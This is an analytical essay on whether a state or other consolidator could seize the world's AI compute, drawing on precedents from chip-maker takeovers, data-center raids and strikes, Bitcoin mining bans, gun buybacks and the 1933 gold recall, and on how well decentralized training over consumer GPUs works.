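AI companies may also be harder to run under government control than steel mills were. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard (2026) assumes that a determined government can rewrite any law in its way, and asks what would happen next. jhallard worked on the technical side of a leading lab and calls such labs "fickle and temperamental beasts". This is one person's impression, and it applies more to the research needed for new models than to the routine work of keeping servers on.

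### The Netherlands and Nexperia

The Dutch government used the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law, to take control of the chip maker Nexperia in late September 2025. The Chinese company Wingtech remained the owner, but the economy minister could block or reverse management decisions. In October, a court in Amsterdam suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, over claims of mismanagement.

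China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant. The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* reports that carmakers including Honda had to halt some production. Beijing lifted the ban after a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping in late October, and the Dutch government gave up its control in November as a "show of goodwill". The company remained divided, with its Chinese unit complaining that the Dutch headquarters had stopped sending it silicon wafers and headquarters accusing the unit of ignoring instructions. In February 2026, the court ordered a formal investigation and upheld Zhang's suspension.

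The dispute was still going on a year after the intervention. Nexperia sued Wingtech, its own Chinese unit and Zhang for about $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia kräver Wingtech på två miljarder dollar i skadestånd* (2026). The court then imposed new restrictions on Wingtech, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the ruling has no legal effect in China, as Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) reports. Foreign rulings can still hurt an owner. Wingtech's shares fell 8.6% the day after it announced the restrictions, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

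Nexperia is a good precedent for taking control of a company by government order and for the retaliation that can follow. The Dutch government controlled the headquarters but not the plant in China, and China's response hurt manufacturers in other countries. The case is weaker evidence about data centers because Nexperia makes simple chips for cars, and the Dutch government never tried to run its machines without its staff. A data center can also work without sending parts to a factory abroad, at least until it runs out of spares.

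### A police raid and a drone attack

German police have shown that a state can seize even a fortified hosting site. In September 2019, more than 600 officers raided CyberBunker, a company that hosted criminal websites in a former military bunker in Traben-Trarbach. They arrested seven people and took hundreds of servers, and a court convicted eight of the operators in 2021. The police had investigated for years beforehand. They wanted the servers as evidence, so they didn't need to keep them running. The raid succeeded in denying the operators their servers, but the site was thousands of times less powerful than a large AI data center.

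The attack on Amazon was much larger. Amazon confirmed that drones directly struck two of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and that another damaged a third, in Bahrain, when it landed nearby. The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water from the fire suppression caused further damage. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati region went offline on March 1. Each zone has its own power, cooling and network, and Amazon designs a region to survive the loss of one zone, not two. Several banks and a ride-hailing company had outages. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, called the attack the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider.

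Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reports that the sites were still offline in mid-September. In Bahrain, the damage from March may not be the only reason. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that Iran claimed in July to have destroyed the hub with cruise missiles, but neither Amazon nor an independent source appears to have confirmed this.

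Drones can evidently put commercial data centers in another country out of use for months. But Iran gained no compute, and Amazon's customers lost less than the damage suggests. The Associated Press described the disruption as localized and limited, and Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions. A consolidator that wanted to deny its rivals all compute would have to hit many sites before the owners could move their most important work. But the struck sites were general cloud data centers, and a developer that lost a very large AI cluster would have much more trouble finding a replacement.

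### Data centers abroad

The main limit on a state acting alone is that some data centers are in other countries. The United States is in the best position, with 72% of the compute supplied since 2022. If that share holds for the whole stock, nearly 9 million H100-equivalents are in other countries, including about 3 million in China.

American companies own some of the foreign sites, and the U.S. government could order the companies to reserve those sites for its use or shut them down remotely. The host country could then occupy the buildings. It would have the same problems with passwords, parts and staff as any other occupier, but it could easily stop the U.S. government from using the chips. Both governments might then be unable to use them.

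Any other state could seize far less. Even a government that seized every chip outside the United States and China would have only 18% of the world's compute, and no government has authority over all those countries. A coalition could seize more, because each member could take the data centers on its own territory without sending troops abroad, but it would still need the United States, and probably China, to join. Occupying data centers in a nuclear-armed country against its will would risk nuclear war, so a consolidator without that country's consent could only sabotage them.

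### The threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rival states can use this threat to restrain each other. If one state seems close to AI powerful enough to dominate the others, or to escape everyone's control, its rivals have a strong reason to stop it. They could disrupt training with cyberattacks, or attack power plants and data centers, which are hard to protect. Each state holds back because it expects to be attacked if it goes too far. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They say it describes incentives that may soon exist between major powers, and deny calling for attacks.

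Barnett and Scher add that each side must be able to sabotage the other's projects as well as see them. They describe increasingly severe steps, from cyberattacks and tampering with models to destroying data centers or chip factories. A state that seized all domestic compute and combined it in one large project would give its rivals both a reason to attack and an obvious target. MAIM is therefore a danger to any consolidator that wants to use the compute it captures.

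*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence is better than an AI race but raises two objections to relying on it. Large data centers may eventually become unnecessary for the most advanced AI, as algorithms and chips improve and developers learn to train models across many sites. Developers may also learn to protect their projects from cyberattacks and secret sabotage. States could then maintain deterrence only by threatening missile strikes, which would be unstable and could lead to nuclear war.

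The second objection is more urgent, because very large data centers are still being built and a state could start protecting them now. The drone attack in the Gulf is only weak evidence about it. Iran was already at war and said it had chosen the Bahrain site because Amazon hosts American military work there, so the attack did not test whether threats can stop an AI project. It also hit data centers in small countries without nuclear weapons. A strike on a site in the United States or China would carry a far greater risk of escalation, and each government might doubt that the other would order one.

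## What happened when states tried to collect dispersed equipment?

There is no record of a government collecting graphics cards from private homes. The best comparisons are attempts to collect Bitcoin miners, guns and gold coins, which suggest that a compulsory recall that paid owners might bring in between 25% and 70% of cards. The range is wide because these comparisons are indirect and the authorities rarely knew how many of the items existed.

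### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run computers that guess numbers until one finds a valid answer and earns its owner new coins. Their chips are built for this one calculation, so the machines can't run AI models. But they are computing hardware with thousands of owners, and many are in ordinary houses and shops. Analysts measure their combined speed in exahashes per second (EH/s). One EH/s is a billion billion guesses per second.

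China banned bitcoin mining in June 2021, but its share of the world's mining power had already fallen from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, according to *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021). Rauchs and his colleagues at the University of Cambridge estimated these shares using location data from four mining pools, which are groups of miners who share their earnings. The four pools had about 37% of the network's computing power.

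In July and August 2021, the pools reported practically no mining in China. In September, China's share of Bitcoin mining was back at 22%, and in January 2022 it was 21%, second only to the United States. In *Bitcoin mining* (2022), the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance considers it unlikely that anyone could have built so much hidden capacity within a month. It is more likely that many miners never stopped. They probably used foreign proxy servers at first, which made their machines appear to be in other countries, and switched to Chinese proxies once they felt safer. To avoid the authorities, they spread out over small sites and used off-grid electricity.

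China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining shut down many machines, at least for a while. Analysts calculate the network's total computing power from how quickly miners find valid answers, so miners can't disguise it by using proxies. The total fell to 57 exahashes per second (EH/s) on June 27, 2021, and didn't return to about 194 EH/s, close to its level before the ban, until December. American mining grew from 26 to 71 EH/s between June 2021 and January 2022, and machines from China probably account for part of that growth.

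The Cambridge figures imply that China had about 40 EH/s in January 2022. If the world total in April 2021 was still near its January 2021 level of 149 EH/s, China had about 70 EH/s before the ban. The country therefore lost a little over 40% of its mining power in seven months. This is a poor measure of confiscation, because many owners shipped their machines abroad. In a worldwide seizure, those owners would have had to hide their machines or hand them over.

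Mining in China continues five years later. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put the country's share at 14.1% in the last quarter of 2025. Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) put it at 12.2%, or about 115 EH/s, in the third quarter of 2026. Both estimates come from Luxor, which sells hardware and services to miners, and they are not directly comparable with Cambridge's.

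If a typical machine makes 150 trillion guesses per second and draws 3.3 kilowatts, 115 EH/s would take about 770,000 machines and 2.5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as 25 data centers of 100 MW each. Chinese utilities and officials are unlikely to have overlooked all of it, so some of them may tolerate the mining or profit from it. Machines in a country with a ban are not necessarily hidden. In Venezuela, mining grew in 2026 although the government had reaffirmed its ban, and a specialist whom Philpot cites attributes most of it to the state itself.

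Nobody outside China knows where the mining machines are. Industry sources told TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) about large shipments to Xinjiang, in the far west. Philpot credits enforcement in Xinjiang with reducing China's covert mining over the past year. But a low bitcoin price also made many miners around the world switch off their older machines.

### Malaysia's raids

Malaysia offers better evidence about seizures because its government publishes the number of machines taken. The police target miners who steal electricity, usually by connecting their machines to the power line ahead of the meter. According to The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025), drones look for unexpected heat above rows of shops and abandoned houses, while officers on the ground carry sensors that detect irregular power use. Some neighbors have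 also helped by complaining about strange bird noises, which turned out to be recordings that miners played to cover the fan noise.

In July 2026, police in the Malaysian state of Johor raided three rented houses and a rented shop with living quarters. They found 71 Bitcoin mining machines, which had been running around the clock for about a month, according to Malaysiakini's *How crypto miners are stealing power in Southeast Asia* (2026). Malay Mail's *Johor police arrest three, seize 71 Bitcoin mining machines* (2026) reports that the police and the national utility had gathered intelligence together, and that the utility put its loss at 67,502 ringgit. The police thought the group could make a profit of 80,000 to 100,000 ringgit a month. The maximum fine for tampering with an electrical installation is 100,000 ringgit, little more than a month's profit, so the possible five years in prison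 are the more serious deterrent.

Malaysian authorities seized 75,578 crypto mining machines in 3,049 raids nationwide between 2022 and May 2026, according to *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026). The Star's *Over 75,000 crypto mining machines seized, 629 arrested since 2022* (2026) reports 629 arrests. The average raid yielded about 25 machines, while a raid on a gamer's home would usually yield one graphics card.

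Miners were still stealing electricity in May 2026, when a deputy minister estimated the theft at RM700 million a year, according to Malay Mail's *Bitcoin mining electricity theft costs Malaysia RM700m a year, says deputy minister* (2026). The Johor machines each used about RM950 of stolen electricity in a month. At that rate, RM700 million would power roughly 61,000 machines for a year. Philpot's estimate of 6 EH/s for Malaysia gives a similar number if a typical machine makes 100 trillion guesses per second, although his estimate should also include miners who pay for their electricity.

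The police seized about 17,000 machines a year, more than a quarter of the number apparently still running. If miners had bought no replacements, the raids would have removed about 55% of the machines in a little over four years. But miners did buy replacements, since new machines are sold around the world. A consolidator that controlled chip factories could prevent miners from replacing seized machines.

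Finding a site did not always lead to a seizure either. DW reports that the utility, Tenaga Nasional, had detected 13,827 illegal mining sites by late 2025. That is more than four times the number of raids, though the counts cover different years. The miners move between empty buildings, so some had probably left before the police came.

Iran lost most of its mining without any raids. After American and Israeli strikes on military and energy sites in late February 2026, its hash rate fell from about 9 EH/s to 2 EH/s, which Philpot attributes to an unstable grid and emergency power cuts. A consolidator could likewise stop dispersed computers by cutting their electricity, without knowing which homes have them. But everyone else in the area would lose power too, and the computers would work again as soon as the power came back.

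### Why a gaming PC is harder to find

The four buildings in Johor held an average of 18 machines. At 3.3 kilowatts each, the machines in one building would draw 59 kilowatts day and night, as much as nearly 50 average American homes. All of that electricity becomes heat, and the fans that remove it are loud.

A gaming PC that draws 400 watts for three hours uses 1.2 kilowatt-hours, less than a typical load in an electric clothes dryer. No utility could pick out that use from a household's daily total. If the owner ran AI models on the PC day and night, it would use 9.6 kilowatt-hours a day, enough to notice on a bill but about what an electric car needs for a 50-kilometer daily commute. A detailed smart meter might reveal the constant draw, though an aquarium or a dehumidifier can look similar.

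Miners who steal electricity leave a clue, because a utility can compare the power it sends into a street with the power its customers pay for. Gamers pay for their electricity, so this comparison would not reveal them. Miners also have a reason to keep their machines running, since a machine earns nothing while it is off. Somebody who keeps a graphics card to use an AI model can switch it on for an hour a week, or put it away for a year. Sales records and data collected by software companies would therefore be better leads than electricity for finding ordinary gaming PCs.

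### New Zealand's gun buyback

Many gaming cards could be collected only if their owners chose to hand them in, and the best evidence about such choices comes from gun buybacks. New Zealand banned most semi-automatic weapons after a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in March 2019. According to the *Auditor-General's overview*, the law passed on April 11 and let owners exchange their weapons for compensation until December 20. The police paid between 25% and 95% of a listed price, depending on condition, and anyone who kept a banned gun without a permit risked up to five years in prison.

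By February 2020, the police had collected or modified 61,332 guns, according to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme*. Police estimates of how many banned guns existed ranged from 54,910 to 240,000, so the surrender rate was 26% on the highest estimate and an impossible 112% on the lowest. Economists who reviewed the estimates had little confidence in any of them, because most guns were unregistered and a few parts can turn a legal gun into a banned one. The Auditor-General declined to draw any conclusion about compliance.

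The police did have records of 15,037 military-style semi-automatics, though older counts were as low as 13,175. Owners had handed in 67% of them by February 2020. Another 28% were going through some other official process, such as an application for a permit to keep the gun. Some of the remaining 817 guns, or 5%, had innocent explanations, such as errors in the records.

Subtracting the recorded guns from the totals leaves about 51,000 unrecorded guns that the police collected or modified, out of as many as 225,000. The surrender rate for unrecorded guns could have been as low as 23%, compared with 67% for recorded ones. Part of this difference may come from overestimating how many guns existed. Still, it makes sense that people are more willing to hand something in when they know the police have their name, and the police telephoned the owners of recorded guns.

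Collecting the guns took a lot of work. The police held 605 collection events, each typically with at least 16 police staff and nine contractors. Dealers' shops took in about 11% of the guns. Transactions totaled more than 36,000, or about 60 per event. The NZ Herald reports that administration cost nearly twice the first estimate and that compensation was likely to reach about NZ$120 million.

A country with 20 million gaming cards would need about 330,000 collection events if each handled 60 owners with one card apiece. At 25 workers per event, they would take more than 8 million working days, or about 72,000 people working full time for the five months that New Zealand's events lasted. A large country could manage this, and it would probably need fewer people, because graphics cards don't require armed guards or checks for ammunition, and owners could mail them in.

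### Australia's guns and America's gold

Australia's buyback was about ten times as large. In 1996, after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania, the federal and state governments agreed to ban most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns. They bought back roughly 650,000 guns at market value over the following year, paying with a temporary increase in the public health insurance levy. Penalties for keeping a banned gun differed by state.

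The share of the country's guns that Australia collected, often put at a fifth, doesn't measure compliance, because most of the other guns were still legal. Several Australian states had no full register, so estimates of the number of banned guns varied widely, as they later did in New Zealand.

When the American government recalled gold in 1933, it had a better idea of how much there was to collect, because the Treasury kept accounts of the coins it had issued. In April, President Roosevelt ordered people to bring most of their gold to a bank by May 1 and exchange it for paper money at the official price of $20.67 an ounce. Each person could keep $100 in gold coins, and collectors could keep rare ones. Hoarders faced a fine of up to $10,000 and up to ten years in prison.

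By May 10, the government had taken in about $300 million in gold coins. At the end of January 1934, the Treasury's accounts still showed $287 million in private hands, which suggests that people had surrendered roughly half. The true rate may have been higher, because some of the missing coins were held legally and owners had probably lost, melted or exported others years before.

Owners who handed in their gold lost money, because in January 1934 the US government raised the price to $35 an ounce, 69% more than it had paid them. Gaming cards could also gain value after a recall, because they would be among the few computers left that can run AI models well. An owner who expects this has a reason to keep a card even if the government offers a fair price at the time of the recall.

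### How gaming cards differ

The entries for gaming cards in this table assume that owners can still get electricity and open-weight models after the seizure.

| | Bitcoin miners | Banned guns | Gold coins | Gaming cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | Thousands, often with many machines each | Tens of thousands in New Zealand | Probably millions | Probably over 100 million worldwide, mostly with one card |
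| Power draw | High and constant | None | None | Moderate, a few hours a day |
| Lawful everyday use | Mining, where it is legal | Hunting, sport, pest control | Savings and payments | Games, video editing, design |
| Resale value | Depends on the bitcoin price | High on the black market | Rose 69% within a year | Would probably rise |
| Usefulness when hidden | None while switched off | Lasts for decades | Lasts forever | Works offline but falls behind newer chips |

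Lawful use makes a recall less popular and more complicated. In New Zealand, 1,750 people applied to keep banned guns, for instance for pest control. By February 2020, the police had approved 611 applications and refused 117, and the rest were pending. Architects, film editors and scientists would have similar reasons to keep their graphics cards, and there could be millions of such claims. Each exemption would leave a working card outside government control.

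A government could also let owners keep their cards in a weakened form. New Zealand subsidized permanent changes that made guns legal, such as reducing the number of rounds they could fire, and gunsmiths had modified 2,717 by late December. Nvidia tried something similar in 2021 by selling gaming cards that limited how fast they could mine Ethereum. Within weeks, the company accidentally released a driver that removed the limit from one model, and by the following year a mining company had found a way around it on most others. A limit on AI work would be even harder to design, because modern games use the same circuits as AI to improve their graphics.

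Hidden graphics cards, unlike hidden gold, become outdated. A gold coin from 1933 still has the value of its metal, while a ten-year-old graphics card is slow and short of memory. But cards would become outdated more slowly if the consolidator stopped the sale of new ones.

Compensating owners would be fairly cheap. If a used card costs $300 on average, which is a guess, all 200 million cards in the world would cost $60 billion, far less than the data center chips in the United States alone would cost. A consolidator could afford to offer several times the old price, which none of the governments in these cases did.

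### A range for planning

| Case | Share collected or removed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, all banned guns | 26% or more | Nobody knew the stock |
| New Zealand, recorded guns | 67% | Another 28% were in other official processes |
| American gold coins | About 50% | Some missing coins were lost, exported or legal |
| Malaysian mining machines | About 55% in over four years | Raids instead of surrender, and ignores replacements |
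| Chinese mining power | A little over 40% in seven months | Many machines went abroad |

New Zealand's two figures, rounded, give a range of 25% to 70% for the share of cards collected. The lower end suits cards whose owners the government can't identify, and the upper end suits cards it can link to a name and address. The results for gold and mining machines fall within this range. If 200 million cards are in use, owners would keep between 60 and 150 million. The share of computing power they kept would depend on which cards those were.

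Owners might hand in an old card and hide their best one, so the government would collect a smaller share of the computing power than of the cards. Evidence from New Zealand is mildly encouraging for a government, since assessors rated 58% of the surrendered guns as new or nearly new and only 2% as poor. However, New Zealand paid more for guns in good condition, so a flat payment per graphics card might bring in mostly old ones.

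The range rests on analogy, because none of these governments tried to collect computers that ordinary households use every day. Both gun buybacks followed massacres that convinced many people a ban was needed. New Zealand's gun owners also needed a license, which they could lose if they disobeyed. Gamers have no license to lose, and many would doubt that their PC endangers anyone, or would distrust a government that wants all the world's computing power for itself.

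A harsher government could collect more than 70%. It could search homes, pay informants, or cut off the internet connection of anyone whose card is missing from its records. Malaysia's raids are weak evidence of how well such searches would work, because police there looked for noisy, hot buildings full of machines, while a graphics card is small enough to hide in a shoebox.

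## Could the remaining machines train new models together?

Owners of gaming and workstation cards can already train a small language model together over the internet. In the Pluralis-8B run, which ended in June 2026, about 100 machines in many places did roughly as much work in 40 days as 25 H100s in a data center would have. The largest training runs by leading developers take more than 10,000 times as much compute. Slow connections are no longer the main obstacle, because researchers have learned to cut the traffic between machines by factors of hundreds or thousands. The bigger problem now is gathering enough machines. Several of the best-known decentralized runs used data-center chips to get enough computing power, and a consolidator would try to seize those chips first.

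### Why the machines have to communicate

Training changes a model's weights in many thousands of small steps. In each step, the machines process a batch of text and calculate a gradient, a list with one number per weight that indicates how to adjust it. The simplest way to share this work is data parallelism, in which every machine holds a full copy of the model and processes part of the batch. The machines then average their gradients and all make the same adjustment. Without the averaging, the copies would diverge, producing many poorly trained models instead of one good one.

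Chips in a data center can do this several times a second. To see how long it would take over home connections, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the example of DeepSeek's V3, which has 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). With batches of 63 million tokens, that makes about 235,000 steps. Each number in the gradient takes up 32 bits and has to travel twice, once up and once down, at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second:

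Time per step = 2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

Total time = 235,000 steps × 8 days ≈ 5,000 years

This is only the communication time. More machines would not shorten it, because each would still have to send and receive a full gradient at every step. At 20 megabits per second, the home upload speed assumed earlier, communication would take 15,000 years.

Large companies can avoid the problem by laying their own cables. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical training run across 23 American sites, linked by fiber that carries 6 million gigabits per second. That is 100 million times the speed of the home connection, yet the network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* calls such a run "distributed", because one organization coordinates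 all the sites, and uses "decentralised" for runs in which many independent owners contribute machines. A consolidator could seize the sites of a distributed run like any other data centers, so decentralized training matters more here.

### Synchronizing less often

DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, lets machines train alone for a while between synchronizations. All machines start with the same weights, θ. Each trains on its own share of the data for H steps and ends up with slightly different weights, θ_m. It then sends the difference, θ − θ_m, and the machines average these differences:

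Δ = average of (θ − θ_m) over all machines

The machines treat Δ as a gradient for one large step, update the shared weights and start again. Communicating only once every H steps cuts the traffic by a factor of H. DiLoCo used values of H up to 500 with only a small loss of quality. At H = 500, the 5,000 years would fall to 10.

The loss grows with the number of machines. According to Epoch AI, going from one machine to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If the loss keeps growing at that rate, a run with 10,000 machines would need six times as much compute as a centralized one to reach the same quality, and a run with a million machines would need about 15 times as much. These are extrapolations, since nobody has tested DiLoCo with anywhere near this many machines, but they suggest the method suits a few large sites better than millions of small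 ones.

The original DiLoCo also makes every machine wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) presents a newer version from Google, in which a central program collects updates from whichever groups of chips are ready and gives more weight to groups that have processed more data. A group that fails can rejoin later. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, this method spent 88% of the time on useful work, compared with 58% for conventional training that could continue with fewer chips. Volunteers' machines drop out far more often, so they would need this tolerance of failures even more.

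### Sending smaller updates

Machines can also shrink each update by rounding its numbers or leaving most of them out. Rounding from 32 bits to 8 or 4 makes the update four or eight times smaller. Leaving numbers out saves more. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each participant divided its update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each. Each number sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block took 896 bits instead of 131,072, making it 146 times smaller. Each participant stored what it left out and added most of it to its next update, so small but persistent corrections were eventually sent.

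Applied to the 671-billion-parameter example, these savings would have the following effect:

| Method | Time spent on communication |
|---|---|
| Synchronizing at every step, 32 bits per number | 5,000 years |
| Every 30 steps | 170 years |
| Every 500 steps | 10 years |
| Every 500 steps, 4 bits per number | 15 months |
| Every 30 steps, with Covenant-72B's compression | 14 months |

The last row is optimistic for a large network, because in Covenant-72B every participant downloaded everyone else's update. One update for the model's 72 billion parameters was about 2 GB, so each of 20 participants had to download about 37 GB per round. With 1,000 participants, each would have to download about 2,000 GB per round, unless a server averaged the updates first.

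The reported speeds also aren't quite consistent. Lidin and colleagues report an average communication time of 70 seconds per round, with downloads limited to 500 megabits per second. At that speed, downloading 37 GB would take ten minutes. A limit of 500 megabytes per second would explain the reported time, but few homes have such a connection.

Rounding numbers and leaving some out both make the updates less accurate. Epoch AI considers the loss of quality modest in practice and expects that bandwidth won't limit decentralized training anytime soon. It also says that many of the methods haven't been tested at large scale or in combination, and that some will probably fail.

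### Splitting the model between machines

All the methods so far require each participant to hold the whole model. That rules out gaming cards for the largest models, which don't fit in the cards' memory even for inference. Training needs several times as much memory.

Pluralis Research, a company that develops decentralized training, therefore gives each machine only a few of the model's layers. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how this worked in Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters. The first machine processes a passage of text through its layers and passes the result to a machine with the next layers, and so on. The last machine compares the model's predictions with the real text and sends corrections back along the same path.

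For a passage of 4,096 tokens, the result that one machine passes to the next would be 671 megabits, which takes more than three seconds to send at 200 megabits per second. Pluralis restricts the layers so that the machines can describe each token with about 50 numbers instead of 5,120, which makes the traffic 100 times smaller. The next machine can restore the full result exactly. The restriction affects the model, which would have about 12 billion parameters without it, but it did not hurt training in Pluralis's smaller experiments.

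Several machines hold the same layers, so they also have to keep their copies similar. Every 20 steps, they average 5% of their weights while they continue training. Averaging all of them would take up to a minute for a single layer on a 200-megabit connection.

Splitting a model between machines gets easier as the model grows. Doubling its width doubles the traffic between machines but quadruples the calculations each layer requires, so each machine spends a larger share of its time computing. Avraham and colleagues conclude that larger models would need less bandwidth relative to compute. But if a model has to be split between more machines, data must pass through more of them in turn, and the delays add up.

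### Improving a model that already exists

Reinforcement learning is easier to decentralize than pretraining, the first and usually longest phase of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, the model tries to solve problems, a program scores its answers, and the training machines adjust the weights to make good answers more likely. Most of the chips' time can go into generating answers, and the machines that do this hardly need to communicate with one another. They only have to download new weights occasionally and send back text, and they can keep working with weights that are a few updates old.

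The startup Prime Intellect used this method for INTELLECT-2 in 2025. More than 800 nodes (each one participant's machine or group of machines) generated answers that were used to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters. Generating the answers took four times as much compute as training on them. However, *Distributed and Decentralised Training* cites tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from. The cause could be the decentralized method or a more general flaw in this kind of training. Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting.

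Developers can also adapt an open-weight model to new subjects by training it on more text. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) reports that a network of consumer-grade GPUs with ordinary internet connections could do this over 40 times faster with compression than without it, with equally good results. People would still have existing open-weight models after a seizure, so adapting them would usually be a better use of scarce machines than training from scratch. But adaptation would not give them a new model comparable to those a consolidator could pretrain with the seized chips.

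### Who supplied the chips

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter and token, which gives the Covenant-72B figure in this table.

| Run | Parameters | Training data | FLOP | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 112 H100s at 14 nodes |
| INTELLECT-2 (2025) | 32 billion | Answers by the model itself | Not given by Epoch AI | Over 800 nodes, chips not specified |
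| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10^23 | Usually about 17 participants with at least eight B200s each |
| Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) | 12 billion | Not stated | Not stated | Google's TPUs in four U.S. regions |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion tokens | 3.1 × 10^22 | About 60 contributors' machines at a time, mostly with consumer and workstation cards, plus 44 of Pluralis's own |

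INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B and Decoupled DiLoCo all used data-center chips. They show that training over long distances works, but they provide little evidence of what gaming PCs could do once those chips are gone.

Covenant-72B is the best evidence that decentralized training can produce a decent model. It answered 67.1% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on almost twice as much data. Llama 2 did better on several other tests. It also dates from 2023, so matching it in 2026 is a modest achievement. Lidin and colleagues note that the models' data and training recipes differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of decentralization. Other decentralized models did much worse. Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model from the startup Nous Research, scored 24.2% on MMLU after its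 first run, about the same as guessing.

The Covenant-72B training run is more relevant to small hidden clusters than to gaming PCs. Each participant needed only one server with eight B200s, which is roughly 20 H100-equivalents and impossible to recognize from outside a building. If owners hid many such servers from a consolidator, they could use the same method to train models together.

The Google run is even further from home computing. Google owned every chip, and *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second between the four regions, at least 100 times the home upload speed of 20 megabits per second. In experiments with Google's Gemma 4 models, the average test score was 64.1%, almost the same as the 64.4% from conventional training.

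The company 0G Labs (2026) says that it trained a larger model than Covenant-72B, with 107 billion parameters, in July 2025 over connections of 1 gigabit per second, and that it began retraining the model publicly in March 2026. The run may not have used more compute than Covenant-72B's, because compute also depends on how much text the model processed.

### A closer look at Pluralis-8B

Volunteers have trained models on their own hardware for years. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) mentions a run, described in 2021, that took 22 days on consumer hardware. The same run would have taken over three months on a server with eight V100s, an older data-center chip. Pluralis later organized a public run with a 7.5-billion-parameter model. Pluralis-8B is more informative because Avraham and colleagues describe the machines in detail.

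Pluralis deliberately excluded powerful data-center chips. Of the 330 nodes that contributed at some point, 55% had an RTX 4090 or 5090, Nvidia's most powerful gaming cards, and 23% had workstation cards. The other 22% had an L40S, a data-center card much weaker than an H100. By the end of the run, the L40S was the most common card, in 35% of active machines.

Few gaming PCs could have joined. Pluralis required a graphics card with at least 24 GB of memory, 80 GB of RAM, a download speed of 200 megabits per second and a network delay of no more than 80 milliseconds. The median node had 504 GB of RAM, while a gaming PC usually has 16 or 32 GB, so many of these consumer cards were probably in servers or rented machines rather than home PCs.

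The run also relied heavily on Pluralis's own machines. Only they handled the first and last layers, which took 30% of the cards' combined speed. Another 20 Pluralis machines helped handle the middle layers. If these were as fast as its others, the company supplied more than half of the computing speed.

The cards had a combined nominal speed equal to that of 40 H100s. Per unit of nominal speed, the network processed 63% as many tokens as H100s in a data center do with a similar model, so it did the work of about 25 H100s, or three ordinary servers. That is above the 5% to 50% efficiency assumed earlier for gaming cards working together over the internet. But the network used selected machines with fast connections and large memories, so the assumed range may still be reasonable for ordinary PCs.

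Contributors came and went throughout, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures, but training slowed little. The model also learned almost as well as in a centralized comparison run, though that run stopped after less than half as many steps. The comparison shows that unreliable machines did little harm. Both runs used the same compressed design, so it doesn't show how much the compression itself reduced quality.

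Repeating the training of GPT-4 at the speed of Pluralis-8B would take about 71 years, based on the earlier estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Finishing in 100 days would require a network 260 times as large, or about 26,000 machines. That is a tiny fraction of the world's gaming PCs, although most would not meet the requirements. It is less certain that the method would still work at that size. About 15 machines shared each group of layers, and Pluralis decided against adding more to the slowest group because extra copies would have been more likely to drift apart. A network of 26,000 machines would need thousands of copies of each group, or a much larger model split into many more pieces, and nobody has tried either.

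Finding willing people may be easier. Pluralis limited the run to about 60 contributors at a time, and 404 of the 612 internet addresses that tried to join never got in. But some of these people may have been attracted by the novelty, and they did not risk prison for taking part.

### Will decentralized runs catch up?

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest decentralized runs used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest runs of all. They were growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for the leading runs, so the gap was shrinking by a factor of four each year:

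Gap after t years = 1,000 ÷ 4^t

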